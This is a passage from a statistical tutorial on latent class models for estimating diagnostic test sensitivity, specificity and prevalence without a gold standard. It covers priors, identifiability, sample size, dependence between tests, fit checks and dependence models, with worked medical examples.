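1. Choose starting values for the prevalence and for each test's sensitivity and specificity.
2. For each cell of the table, calculate the probability that a case is diseased, and use it to draw a random number of diseased cases.
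3. Treat these numbers as real. Draw a new prevalence from a beta distribution in which the diseased cases are added to a and the healthy ones to b. Draw each sensitivity and specificity in the same way, from the relevant cases.
4. Return to step 2.

Joseph and colleagues ran 20,500 cycles and discarded the first 500, which might still reflect the starting values. The remaining 20,000 draws describe the posterior distribution, which is how plausible different parameter values are after seeing the data. The middle 95% of the draws for a parameter form its 95% credible interval.

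### Ruling out the mirror solution

A Gibbs sampler that moves freely between the original solution and the mirror solution will visit them equally often if the priors favour neither. The draws for a sensitivity of 80% could then be a mixture of values near 80% and values near the mirror solution's sensitivity, perhaps 20%, and their average would describe neither solution. Kadane (2026), in *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests*, excludes the solution in which good chlamydia tests appear very inaccurate.

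Requiring J to be above zero does the same thing explicitly. Erdfelder and Moshagen build this requirement into the model by assuming that a test detects the true state with probability D and otherwise guesses. D then equals Youden's J, so J cannot be negative because D is a probability. With data for the Mini Mental State Examination, a dementia questionnaire, the unconstrained model allowed either a sensitivity of 86.4% with a specificity of 87.2%, or a sensitivity of 12.8% with a specificity of 13.6%. The constrained model allowed only the first pair and fitted exactly as well.

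However, neither version fitted especially well. The measure of misfit was 12.1, and a correct model with the same four degrees of freedom would give a value above 9.5 only one time in twenty. The constraint only chooses between two labels for the same solution, so it cannot correct a wrong model. It also makes weak tests look better than they are, because if a test is worthless, an estimate that cannot fall below zero can only err upwards.

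### When the priors decide the answer

Kadane argues that Bayesians need not worry about identifiability, because a prior and a model always yield a posterior distribution. In his example, a researcher wants to know two quantities but can observe only their sum. The observations are informative about each quantity, but even unlimited data would determine only the sum, and how it divides between the two would still depend on the prior.

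Joseph and colleagues faced this problem with two tests for *Strongyloides*, an intestinal worm, in 162 Cambodian refugees who arrived in Montreal in 1982 and 1983. A blood test (serology) was positive in 125 people, a stool examination in 40, and both in 38. Prevalence was therefore 77% by serology and 25% by stool examination, and there were only three proportions from which to estimate five unknowns.

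A panel of experts provided ranges for the accuracy of both tests, while the prior for prevalence was flat. These are the 95% intervals before and after the analysis:

| | Prior | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevalence | 3–98% | 52–91% |
| Stool examination: Se | 7–47% | 22–44% |
| Stool examination: Sp | 89–99% | 91–99% |
| Serology: Se | 63–92% | 80–95% |
| Serology: Sp | 31–96% | 36–95% |

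The researchers learned almost nothing from the data about the specificity of serology. For the specificity of the stool examination, the prior carried as much information as test results from 75 uninfected people, about twice as many as the sample probably contained.

A little arithmetic shows what the counts leave open. Suppose the stool examination never gives a false positive. All 40 people it flagged are then infected, and serology detected 38 of them, a sensitivity of 95%. The specificity of serology can still take many values:

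| Specificity of serology | Prevalence | Sensitivity of stool examination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 81% | 30% |
| 50% | 60% | 41% |
| 35% | 41% | 61% |

Every row reproduces the four counts exactly. The last row looks implausible only because the experts thought the stool examination detects at most about 45% of infections. The lower end of the interval for prevalence, 52%, depends heavily on that opinion. The interval became 41–91% when Joseph and colleagues widened all the experts' ranges by ten percentage points, and 58–94% when they narrowed them by the same amount.

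Priors are still better than treating uncertain values of sensitivity and specificity as known. With serology alone, the interval for prevalence was 23–99%. Fixing the test's sensitivity at 80% and its specificity at 70% would have narrowed the interval to 78–99%, even though nobody knew those values exactly.

Data can sometimes show that a prior is wrong. Speybroeck and colleagues asked four experts about malaria tests and compared their answers with surveys in Peru, Cambodia and Vietnam. In Vietnam the results conflicted with the belief that microscopy detects at least 70% of infections, and with a similar belief about an antibody test. When they lowered both limits to 40%, the conflict disappeared. This kind of check works only where the data are informative, so a mistaken prior about how the refugees' infections divide between the rows of the last table would cause no conflict.

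### How many cases are enough

If a model is not identifiable, a larger sample narrows the intervals only up to a point. Dendukuri, Bélisle and Joseph (2010), in *Bayesian sample size for diagnostic test studies*, planned a new *Strongyloides* study using the refugee results as priors. They wanted an interval for prevalence ten percentage points wide, but with the same two tests, no sample size could narrow it below about 30 points.

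Adding an independent third test with a sensitivity and specificity of 60–80% made the goal achievable on average with 5,660 people. Guaranteeing the width in 95% of possible data sets would take about 24,000 people. A conventional calculation that assumes a perfect test gives 384 at most.

The benefit of a third test depends on its quality. Dendukuri and colleagues calculated the sample needed for the same average width in several situations. Here a "moderate" test has a sensitivity and specificity of 60–80%, and a "good" test has 85–95%:

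| Expected prevalence | Tests 1 and 2 | Test 3 | Sample with two tests | Sample with three tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2–24% | moderate | good | 3,368 | 222 |
| 2–24% | good | moderate | 132 | 133 |
| 30–50% | moderate | good | no sample suffices | 654 |
| 30–50% | good | moderate | 463 | 397 |

("No sample suffices" means that 100,000 people were not enough, at which point the search stopped.)

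Estimating a test's accuracy usually takes more cases than estimating prevalence, because only diseased cases provide information about sensitivity. The required sample was 2,120 for a new test of unknown accuracy, used alongside one moderate and one good test, when prevalence was also unknown. It fell to 416 when the researchers knew that prevalence was about 70%, and rose to nearly 10,000 when prevalence was unknown and the two established tests shared errors. These figures assume that the priors are right, so a study that relies on mistaken expert opinion could reach its target interval width with an interval that excludes the true value.

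### Reporting standards

Because the results of these models depend heavily on choices that are not visible in the results, Kostoulas and colleagues published a reporting guideline in 2017. It adapts STARD, the standard checklist for diagnostic accuracy studies, to studies without a reference test. The EQUATOR Network, which catalogues reporting guidelines for health research, says in its *STARD-BLCM* entry that the guideline covers the design, conduct and results of studies that use Bayesian latent class models. The network cautions that reporting guidelines are not tools for judging whether a study is well designed.

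*Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients*, a 2025 study in Nairobi, follows the published standards and states its assumptions. It had only one population, so it used three tests, which leaves no spare proportions. It justifies independence on the ground that the tests have different targets. But two of them detect antibodies, so a patient who produces few antibodies could be negative on both. Readers can see this weakness because the study reports it, but the data cannot show how much it matters.

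Clear reporting also lets readers catch simpler mistakes. Sisay, Hartnack and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating diagnostic accuracies of Panbio test and RT-PCR*, gave a rapid coronavirus test (Panbio) and a laboratory PCR test to 438 people at four health facilities in Addis Ababa. They describe their priors, ran three separate chains of 50,000 cycles to check that all reached the same result, and repeated the analysis with other priors. Their summary gives these estimates:

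| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panbio | 99.6% | 93.4% | 158 |
| PCR | 89.3% | 99.1% | 196 |

These figures cannot all be right. Panbio's estimated sensitivity is higher than PCR's and its specificity is lower, so it should have been positive more often at any prevalence, but it was positive less often. Swapping the two tests' estimates gives about 196 positives for PCR and 163 for Panbio at a prevalence of 41%, close to the actual counts. The most likely explanation is that the labels were swapped somewhere in the analysis or the write-up. If so, the rapid test missed about one infection in ten, rather than almost none as stated in the summary.

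## How dependence between tests biases the estimates

Most of the calculations so far assumed conditional independence, which real tests often violate. A latent class model's estimates of their accuracy can then be badly wrong even when the model reproduces the data perfectly.

### Why tests share errors

Two tests may depend on the same biological signal. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) gives the example of tests that measure the same biomarker. Tests that share a sample or an operator can also fail together, since a badly taken swab may cause every test run on it to give a wrong result. Walter and Irwig point out that human readers can share errors because of their training. AI judges may also share errors for this reason.

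Tests that work in completely different ways can still share errors, because mild cases are harder for all of them to detect. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, describes a related problem with conditions defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale. Clinicians are likely to make the same mistakes about patients close to the cut-off.

An invented example shows how severity produces dependence. Suppose a fifth of diseased patients have a mild form, and the two tests err independently within each row:

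| | Share of diseased | Test 1 detects | Test 2 detects | Both detect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe cases | 80% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Mild cases | 20% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| All diseased | 100% | 90% | 80% | 78% |

If the tests were independent among all diseased patients, both would detect the disease in 90% × 80%, or 72%, of them. The other six percentage points come from mixing severe and mild cases. Readership of Lazarsfeld's journals became associated in the same way when he mixed readers with different levels of education. Here the mixing occurs within the diseased class, where the model assumes there is none.

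Healthy people can differ too. For instance, some may carry a harmless relative of the microbe that sets off both tests.

### Measuring the dependence

The covariance among the diseased is the share of diseased cases positive on both tests, minus the product of the two sensitivities. In the example it is 0.78 − 0.72, or 0.06. The covariance among the healthy is the share of healthy cases positive on both tests, minus the product of the two false positive rates.

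Within each class, a positive covariance adds the same amount to both cells where the tests agree and subtracts it from both cells where they disagree, so each test's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

The covariance has an upper limit because two tests cannot both detect more cases than the less sensitive one detects alone. Among the diseased the limit is

min(Se₁, Se₂) − Se₁ × Se₂,

which is 0.80 − 0.72, or 0.08, in the example. The limit among the healthy has the same form, with specificities in place of sensitivities. Covariances can also be negative, and Subtil and colleagues give the lower limits as well. Among the diseased in the example, the lower limit is −0.02, at which no patient is missed by both tests.

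Dividing the covariance of 0.06 by √(Se₁(1 − Se₁)Se₂(1 − Se₂)) gives a correlation of 0.5. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* uses the midpoint between zero and the covariance's upper limit to represent moderate dependence. The upper limit here is 0.08, so the midpoint is 0.04, and a covariance of 0.06 is fairly strong by that standard.

### Shared errors in the two-population example

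Now take the earlier example with two populations of 2,000 cases. Keep its prevalences and the accuracy of both tests, but add a covariance of 0.06 among the diseased and 0.02 among the healthy. The second figure is a correlation of about 0.31, and slightly less than half of its upper limit of 0.045. The counts change as follows:

| | +, + | +, − | −, + | −, − |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Population A, independent errors | 725 | 225 | 175 | 875 |
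| Population A, shared errors | 805 | 145 | 95 | 955 |
| Population B, independent errors | 153 | 117 | 187 | 1,543 |
| Population B, shared errors | 201 | 69 | 139 | 1,591 |

Each test is positive exactly as often as before, but the two tests agree more. An analyst who still assumes independence would draw the line through the two new points, find where it meets the curved surface, and get these estimates:

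| | True value | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test 1: Se, Sp | 90%, 95% | 98.3%, 97.6% |
| Test 2: Se, Sp | 80%, 90% | 86.8%, 92.1% |
| Prevalence in A | 50% | 47.0% |
| Prevalence in B | 10% | 11.6% |

Test 1 appears to miss 1.7% of diseased cases when it misses 10%. Checking the model's fit would not reveal this error, because the estimates reproduce all eight counts exactly. Weaker dependence causes less bias, but with both covariances at the midpoints of their ranges, the estimated sensitivity of test 1 would still be 95.5% instead of 90%.

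The error is even larger when the two tests are combined. Stryhn, Lind and colleagues (2000) point out in *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases* that when a positive result on either test counts as positive, dependence makes the combination less sensitive than it would be if the tests were independent. In this example, 8% of diseased people test negative on both tests, but the fitted model estimates 0.2%. Of the 955 people in population A who test negative on both, 80 have the disease, while the model predicts about two.

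Adding more populations does not help if the covariances are the same in all of them, because every population's point still lies on the same line. For example, a third population with a prevalence of 30% would give counts of 503, 107, 117 and 1,273. The model would estimate its prevalence at 29.3% and reproduce these counts exactly too. A researcher with ten populations would see a perfect fit and might understandably mistake it for strong evidence of independence.

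Very strong dependence could be detectable because it can produce an impossible estimate. If the covariance among the diseased were above about 0.072, the line would give test 1 a sensitivity above 100%. Dependence could also be detectable if the covariances differed between populations, since that could move the points off the line.

### Which way the bias goes

With dependence, the surplus agreement between two tests becomes

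p × (1 − p) × J₁ × J₂ + p × (covariance among diseased) + (1 − p) × (covariance among healthy).

In population A this raises the surplus from 14.9 to 18.9 percentage points. The independence model has only the first term, so it attributes the whole surplus to the tests' accuracy and the prevalence. Positive covariances therefore make the tests look more accurate than they are.

If only the diseased group has a covariance, the two-population model has a simple bias. It overestimates the sensitivity of test 1 by

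covariance among diseased ÷ J₂.

With a covariance of 0.06 and a J₂ of 0.70, this is 8.6 percentage points. The overestimate in the table is slightly smaller, at 8.3 points, because the healthy group also has a covariance. The bias is larger when the other test is less accurate, because the same covariance is then divided by a smaller J.

Vacek studied this bias in 1985 by adding covariances to the Hui–Walter model. Walter and Irwig report that positive covariances generally cause the model to underestimate the error rates, while the estimated prevalence can be too high or too low. The true prevalence does not affect the bias in the error rates.

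The line runs through the same two points, one for the diseased and one for the healthy, whichever populations the researcher samples, so prevalence cannot affect where it meets the surface. Dependence among the diseased pushes the diseased end of the line outwards, so every population appears further from that end and its estimated prevalence is too low. Dependence among the healthy pushes the healthy end outwards and makes the estimate too high. Both happen in the example, and their effects cancel at a prevalence of about 24%, which is why the estimate was too low in population A and too high in population B.

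Negative dependence reverses the bias, making the model underestimate the tests' accuracy, because the tests agree less than independent tests would. Subtil and colleagues explain that it can arise when tests identify different subgroups of people with the condition, so that one test tends to catch the cases the other misses. But negative dependence can only be weak when the tests are accurate. With the covariance among the diseased at its lower limit of −0.02 and none among the healthy, the estimated sensitivity of test 1 would be 87.1%, only about three percentage points too low.

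*An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* considers negative dependence very unlikely between tests with similar procedures, because it would mean that greater biological similarity reduces agreement. Negative dependence is more plausible when researchers deliberately choose tests that work differently, but this difference is also the usual argument for assuming independence.

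### How serious the bias is

Dependence between tests does not always bias the estimates much. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) simulated two tests whose results depend on a hidden characteristic of the patient. Ignoring the dependence between the tests generally caused little bias, even when the characteristic had a moderate effect.

In the example with mild cases, the covariance equals the share of mild cases, times the share of severe cases, times the product of the two tests' drops in sensitivity between severe and mild cases. Those drops were 50 and 75 percentage points. If each were 20 points, the covariance would be 0.0064, and the model would overestimate the sensitivity of test 1 by less than one point. A few cases that are slightly harder to detect therefore cause little bias. The bias becomes serious when both tests miss nearly all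 the cases in a sizeable group.

A biased latent class model may still be better than treating an imperfect test as a gold standard. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) found that wrongly assuming independence led to bias and poor coverage, meaning that the 95% intervals contained the true value too rarely, but that the gold-standard approach was much worse.

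This does not always hold. If test 2 serves as the reference in the example with shared errors, test 1 has an apparent sensitivity of 89.4% in population A and 59.1% in population B. The first figure is closer to the true 90% than the latent class estimate of 98.3%, and the second is much further away. The first is close only because two biases happen to nearly cancel, as the reference's errors lower the apparent sensitivity and the shared errors raise it. Walter, Macaskill and colleagues describe how the balance between these biases changes with prevalence. If both tests have a sensitivity and specificity of 80% and their errors have a moderate positive dependence, the apparent sensitivity is too low at low prevalence and too high at high prevalence. Apparent specificity shows the opposite pattern.

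### An independent test gets the blame

When two tests share errors and a third does not, the third looks worse than it is. In the earlier example of a hospital that ran three tests on 4,000 patients, if tests 1 and 2 have the covariances from this section, patients positive on test 3 have the new counts for population A, and those negative on it have the new counts for population B. The independence model gives the same inflated estimates for tests 1 and 2. It estimates test 3's sensitivity at 80.2% and its specificity at 62.5%, while the true values are 83.3% and 64.3%.

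In simulations with three or four observers, Torrance found that those who shared errors appeared more accurate than they were, while independent observers appeared less accurate than they were. An investigator who used such results to choose between tests might discard the only test whose errors were independent of the others'.

According to Torrance, the most dangerous situation is a low prevalence combined with a high false positive rate, which is common in screening. Suppose that in the three-test example 1% of patients have the disease and test results covary only among the healthy, again with a covariance of 0.02. The model then treats many shared false positives as true cases and estimates the prevalence at 4.2%. Because test 3 is negative for many of these supposed cases, its estimated sensitivity falls to 47%.

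### Checking the fit

With four tests in one population, there are spare proportions for checking the fit. Analysts commonly fit the independence model first and then use three kinds of check:

- The χ² statistic takes the difference between the observed and predicted count for each pattern of results, squares it, divides it by the predicted count, and adds up the answers.
- The G² statistic serves the same purpose but uses the logarithm of the ratio of observed to predicted counts.
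- A residual correlation plot shows, for each pair of tests, the observed correlation minus the one the model predicts.

Analysts can also calculate χ² and G² separately for each pair of tests. If two tests agree more often than the model predicts, analysts often add a dependence term for that pair.

Okkaoglu and colleagues tested this practice on simulated data. Each data set had four tests, and only tests 1 and 2 shared errors, only among the diseased. The researchers varied five things:

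- the sample size was 500, 2,000 or 5,000;
- prevalence was 20% or 50%;
- sensitivities were 60% or 90%, in six combinations;
- specificities were 60% or 90%, in seven combinations;
- the covariance was 50% or 90% of its upper limit.

They simulated 1,000 data sets for each of the 504 resulting settings, fitted the independence model with flat priors to all 504,000, and excluded the 6.1% for which the fitting procedure did not converge.

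The model overestimated the sensitivities of tests 1 and 2 by a median of 9.4 percentage points, and the middle 95% of errors ran from −0.3 to 39.7 points. The model also tended to underestimate the prevalence and the specificities of tests 3 and 4. The 95% intervals for the sensitivities of tests 1 and 2 contained the true values only about 18% of the time. With 5,000 people, this fell to about 5%, because larger samples narrowed the intervals around the wrong values.

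The checks often noticed that something was wrong but usually pointed to the wrong tests:

| | Detected a poor overall fit | Flagged tests 1 and 2 (dependent) | Flagged tests 3 and 4 (independent) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residual correlation plot | 74.3% | 12.1% | 64.9% |
| G² | 64.5% | 10.3% | 49.7% |
| χ² | 67.5% | 10.3% | 49.5% |

With 5,000 people, the residual plot flagged the right pair in 17.3% of data sets and the wrong pair in 80.0%. When the covariance rose from 50% to 90% of its limit, the rate of flagging the right pair fell from 15.3% to 9.2%, and the rate of flagging the wrong pair rose from 54.8% to 74.3%. An analyst who followed the plots would usually add a dependence term for two independent tests and leave out the term that was needed.

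These averages depend on the settings the researchers chose, and they acknowledge that some settings, such as those in which every test is poor, may be unrealistic. But Subtil, de Oliveira and Gonçalves had already found the same problem in *Conditional dependence diagnostic in the latent class model* (2012), which examined the usual checks to warn practitioners of their shortcomings. Okkaoglu and colleagues report that the residual plots in that study also tended to point to the wrong pair of tests, and that the checks detected dependence at most about half the time.

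### Why the wrong pair is blamed

In one of the settings that Okkaoglu and colleagues examine closely, half of 2,000 people are diseased, all four tests have a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and the covariance between tests 1 and 2 is half its limit. If tests 1 and 2 were independent, they would both miss about 10 of the 1,000 diseased people. Because they share errors, they both miss about 55, and tests 3 and 4 both detect about 45 of those.

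These 45 people are negative on two tests and positive on two others. They have the disease, but the independence model can also treat them as healthy people with two false positives. Doing so makes tests 1 and 2 look more sensitive, tests 3 and 4 less specific, and the disease rarer, which is the pattern of bias in the simulations. It also puts a group of people who are positive on both test 3 and test 4 among the supposedly healthy. Tests 3 and 4 then appear to share false positives. (A real fit gives each person a probability of disease and does not move whole groups, but the effect is similar.)

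The figures for pairwise agreement show the result:

| | Observed agreement | Agreement predicted by the fitted model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests 1 and 2 | 87% | 86% |
| Tests 3 and 4 | 82% | 79% |
| Every other pair | 82% | 82% |

Okkaoglu and colleagues conclude that the model tends to fit the pair of tests with the highest agreement, which is usually the dependent pair, so the misfit appears elsewhere. In their view, the checks correctly show where the model fits poorly, but this is a bad guide to where it needs a dependence term.

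In one exception, tests 3 and 4 had a sensitivity and specificity of 90% and tests 1 and 2 had only 60%. The residual plot then flagged the correct pair, tests 1 and 2, in every data set and never flagged another pair. Tests 3 and 4 now had the highest agreement, so the model fitted them well and left the dependence between tests 1 and 2 visible. But the model's estimates were also unbiased in this setting, so the analyst had less need for the check.

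*A Monte Carlo evaluation of three methods to detect local dependence* (2013) also found that the usual pairwise χ² check does not perform as intended, but that two alternatives performed adequately. One simulates data to work out how large the pairwise differences should be by chance. The other, the score test, estimates whether a dependence term for a given pair would improve the fit. Oberski and Vermunt (2018), in *The Expected Parameter Change (EPC) for Local Dependence Assessment in Binary Data*, estimate the size and direction of each possible dependence and demonstrate this on medical experts' ratings of X-rays. None of these methods can detect dependence between two tests whose covariances are constant across populations, because the independence model already fits such data perfectly.

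Okkaoglu and colleagues say analysts should ideally decide which tests depend on each other before seeing the data, based on how the tests work. Where nobody knows enough to do this, they suggest adding dependence terms one at a time and comparing the models by a measure that rewards good fit and penalises extra terms.

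## Models that allow tests to share errors

An analyst who suspects that tests share errors can add terms for dependence to the latent class model. Statisticians have proposed several kinds of terms, based on different explanations for why the errors coincide. All of them add unknowns to the model, and the data often have too few independent proportions to estimate any more.

In the example with severe and mild cases, test 1 detected 90% of all diseased patients, test 2 detected 80%, and both detected 78%, compared with the 72% expected if the tests had erred independently among these patients. Each model below can reproduce the 90%, 80% and 78% detection rates.

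### Covariance terms

Vacek's approach adds the two covariances described earlier to the cell table, one for diseased patients (0.06 in the example) and one for healthy patients. It does not specify what causes the shared errors, and it assumes that every diseased patient has the same chance of detection.

Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, fitted this model to two tests in one population, which gives three proportions from which to estimate seven unknowns. They gave each covariance a prior between zero and its upper limit. Because the model is not identifiable, the results depend on the priors however large the sample is. An analyst who knows the covariance precisely can correct for it. Without that knowledge, the intervals will usually be wider.

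Few studies indicate how strongly the errors of two tests depend on each other. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* used data on pigs with confirmed infection status to calculate this dependence for two toxoplasmosis tests. It was 0.33 for positive results and 0.49 for negative ones, on a scale where 1 means that the tests make the same mistakes.

With three tests, the share of diseased cases positive on all of them is

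Se₁Se₂Se₃ + c₁₂Se₃ + c₁₃Se₂ + c₂₃Se₁ + c₁₂₃,

where c₁₂ is the covariance between tests 1 and 2, and c₁₂₃ covers any agreement that the pairs do not explain. As noted earlier, three tests in one population supply too few proportions to estimate all these terms. The same paper proposes an algorithm that alternates between two steps. It holds the covariances fixed while EM estimates the accuracies, then assigns each case to its more probable class and recalculates the covariances. Each step has enough data, but the procedure as a whole does not, so the starting values do much of the work of a prior.

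Covariances can also push a cell's probability below 0 or above 1. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, note that simple formulas for the permitted range of the covariances rarely exist for more than two tests. Analysts often discard draws with impossible probabilities, which can change the prior considerably.

### Covariances in a coronavirus study

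*Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests* compared a rapid antigen test with PCR in 1,462 people at a Swiss testing centre in early 2021:

| | Both positive | PCR only | Antigen only | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symptoms | 81 | 35 | 1 | 993 |
| Known exposure | 3 | 4 | 0 | 52 |
| Other reasons | 8 | 10 | 1 | 274 |

(The published table has 247 in the last cell, but the row's total of 293 requires 274.)

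With PCR as the gold standard, the antigen test detected 92 of 141 infections, or 65%. The latent class model raised this to 82.7%, because it treated about 30 of the 49 people positive only on PCR as false positives. The researchers then added a covariance between the two sensitivities and kept the priors the same:

| | Without covariance | With covariance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Antigen test: Se | 83.7% (67.7–100) | 83.4% (67.1–100) |
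| PCR: Se | 98.7% (95.9–100) | 98.0% (92.7–100) |
| Antigen test: Sp | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| PCR: Sp | 97.7% | 97.6% |

The estimates hardly changed, but the priors allowed little change. Both versions assumed 95% certainty that PCR detects more than 90% of infections, with 99% as the most likely figure. If PCR misses very few infections, there can be very few that both tests miss. At the sensitivities in the right-hand column, the covariance cannot exceed 0.017.

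Both tests could plausibly miss the same infections here, because they used the same swab. Suppose the swab picked up no virus from one infected person in five. Those people would test like uninfected people. The antigen test's sensitivity would then be 66% and PCR's 79%, and prevalence among people with symptoms would be 10.9% instead of 8.7%. Every cell would have the same expected count as in the independence model. Only the prior on PCR makes this solution less likely, so the researchers' finding of "no evidence" for dependence is only weak support for independence.

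The priors mattered much less under independence, where the data can determine every unknown. Across six combinations of priors, the antigen test's estimated sensitivity ranged only from 82.7% to 85.3%.

### A trait that affects every test

The latent trait model gives the shared errors a cause. Qu, Tan and Kutner (1996), in *Random Effects Models in Latent Class Analysis for Evaluating Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests*, introduced it for cases where the reference test is missing or imperfect. Each patient has a hidden trait z, such as the severity of the infection, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Test j is positive in that patient with probability

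Φ(aⱼ + bⱼz),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The value of b determines how strongly the test depends on the trait. Diseased and healthy people have separate values of a and b. Among people with the same true state and the same z, the tests are independent.

Averaged over all diseased patients, the sensitivity is Φ(a/√(1 + b²)). Setting a₁ = 2.87, a₂ = 1.88 and both b's to 2 reproduces the example:

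| Severity (z) | Test 1 detects | Test 2 detects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (typical) | 99.8% | 97% |
| −1 | 81% | 45% |
| −2 | 13% | 2% |
| All diseased | 90% | 80% |

The model restricts which patterns of dependence are possible. The correlation between the underlying scores of two tests is the product of their r values, where r = b/√(1 + b²). Here the correlation is 0.8. Suppose tests 1 and 2 detect antibodies, and tests 3 and 4 detect the parasite itself. The tests within each pair can be correlated only if all four r values differ from zero, but then tests from different pairs are correlated too. A second hidden trait would avoid this but add more unknowns. Many analysts instead give all the dependent tests the same b, which makes the model easier to fit but even less flexible.

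### A group that no test gets wrong

Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, used a finite mixture, which replaces the continuous trait with two groups. Every test detects the disease in a share η of diseased patients, the clear cases. Test j detects it in the remaining patients with probability wⱼ, and errors in that group are independent. The sensitivity is therefore

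Seⱼ = η + (1 − η)wⱼ.

The model reproduces the example when η is 75%, w₁ is 60% and w₂ is 20%. Healthy people have a separate share of clear cases. In *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*, Erosheva and Joutard describe the finite mixture and latent trait models as the basis of several later methods.

The finite mixture model does not hold if a test can miss even an obvious case, for instance because of a laboratory mix-up. The original example had no group of clear cases, since test 2 missed 5% of severe infections. With only two tests, this does not affect the fit.

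### A separate term for each pair

In the multivariate probit model, each patient has a hidden score on every test, and a test is positive when its score is above zero. The scores follow a joint normal distribution, and each pair of tests has its own correlation among the diseased and another among the healthy. A test's sensitivity is Φ of its average score among the diseased, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In the example, the average scores are 1.28 and 0.84, and the correlation between the two tests' scores is 0.8.

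The latent trait model is the special case of the probit model in which every correlation is a product of r's. The general probit model doesn't have that restriction and also allows negative correlations.

Log-linear models work with the counts directly. Let y be 1 for a positive result and 0 for a negative one. For two tests, the share of diseased patients with each pattern is proportional to

exp(λ₁y₁ + λ₂y₂ + λ₁₂y₁y₂).

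Dividing by the total over all patterns guarantees valid probabilities. The interaction λ₁₂ is the logarithm of an odds ratio, which in the example is (0.78 × 0.08)/(0.12 × 0.02), or 26, so λ₁₂ is about 3.26. A test's sensitivity is the sum of the shares of all patterns in which it is positive. With more than two tests, the usual version includes only interactions between pairs of tests, so it can miss dependence that involves three or more at once.

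The following counts are for T tests in one population, with dependence allowed in both classes:

| | Formula | 3 tests | 4 tests | 5 tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free proportions in the data | 2^T − 1 | 7 | 15 | 31 |
| Unknowns: independence | 2T + 1 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Finite mixture | 2T + 3 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Latent trait, one b per class | 2T + 3 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Latent trait, separate b's | 4T + 1 | 13 | 17 | 21 |
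| Covariance, probit or log-linear, all pairs | T² + T + 1 | 13 | 21 | 31 |

Three tests are too few for any of the dependence models unless the analyst adds restrictions or informative priors. With five tests, a model that allows dependence between every pair of tests needs all the observed proportions to estimate its parameters, leaving none to check the fit.

### Same counts, different accuracies

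An invented example shows why the choice of model matters. Suppose three tests never give false positives and all have the same sensitivity. Of 6,000 people, 600 are positive on all three tests, 600 on exactly two, 600 on exactly one and 4,200 on none, with each group divided evenly among its possible patterns. Two of the models then give these solutions:

| | Latent trait (b = 1) | Finite mixture (η = 20%) |
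| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity of each test | 50% | 60% |
| Prevalence | 40% | 33.3% |
| Diseased people missed by all three tests | 600 | 200 |

The latent trait model and the finite mixture model both reproduce every count exactly. Their estimates differ only for the 4,200 people who tested negative on all three tests. The latent trait model implies that many infections are hard for all three tests to detect, while in the finite mixture model each test has a 50% chance of detecting any infection outside the clear group.

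A fourth test would separate the two models in this example because the tests have equal sensitivities and no false positives. Real tests differ in accuracy and give false positives, so both models have more freedom to fit the data. According to a summary from the National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd found that estimates depend on the assumed dependence structure, yet competing structures are "generally nearly impossible" to distinguish. Koukounari and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, review this literature and report that telling the latent trait model from the finite mixture is typically very difficult with ten or fewer tests. More tests and larger samples may help, but few diseases have ten tests. Albert and Dodd later turned to verifying the true state of some cases.

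The Thai melioidosis data pose the same problem. Keddie and colleagues, in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, refitted them with different assumptions about dependence among the four antibody tests. They kept culture's specificity at 100%. The last two columns compare the predictions with the number of patients who were positive or negative on all five tests:

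| Dependence among antibody tests | Culture: Se | ELISA: Sp | All positive (observed: 69) | All negative (observed: 60) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61% | 97% | 49 | 55 |
| In infected patients | 60% | 97% | 63 | 50 |
| In uninfected patients | 74% | 88% | 49 | 62 |
| In both | 67% | 95% | 65 | 58 |

The last model predicted the data best, but only slightly better than the two above it. Culture may therefore miss about a quarter of infections or about 40%, depending on an assumption for which these data provide little evidence either way. The 95% interval for the estimate of 74% is 59% to 97%.

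### Simulations with a latent trait

Keddie and colleagues also simulated studies of 500 people, half of them infected. Four antibody tests shared errors through a single trait, and a fifth test, modelled on culture, was independent. They placed the dependence among the infected, the uninfected, both or neither, and generated 1,000 data sets for each case. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true value when only infected people had dependent results:

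| Fitted model | Antibody tests: Se | Culture: Sp |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culture assumed perfect | 89.1% | 0% |
| Independence | 80.4% | 8.3% |
| Dependence in infected people | 95.5% | 96.9% |
| Dependence in uninfected people | 79.4% | 8.4% |
| Dependence in both | 95.0% | 96.7% |

Allowing for dependence in the wrong class was no better than ignoring it. The model again did worst on the independent test, whose specificity it underestimated.

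Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for dependence among infected people even when it may not exist. Doing so reduced efficiency by at most 2% when all the tests were in fact independent. The most general model was harder to fit, and 3% to 13% of its runs failed the convergence checks. The simulated dependence had exactly the form that the models assumed, with one trait affecting all four tests equally, so the results don't show what happens when that form is wrong.

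### Comparing the probit and latent trait models

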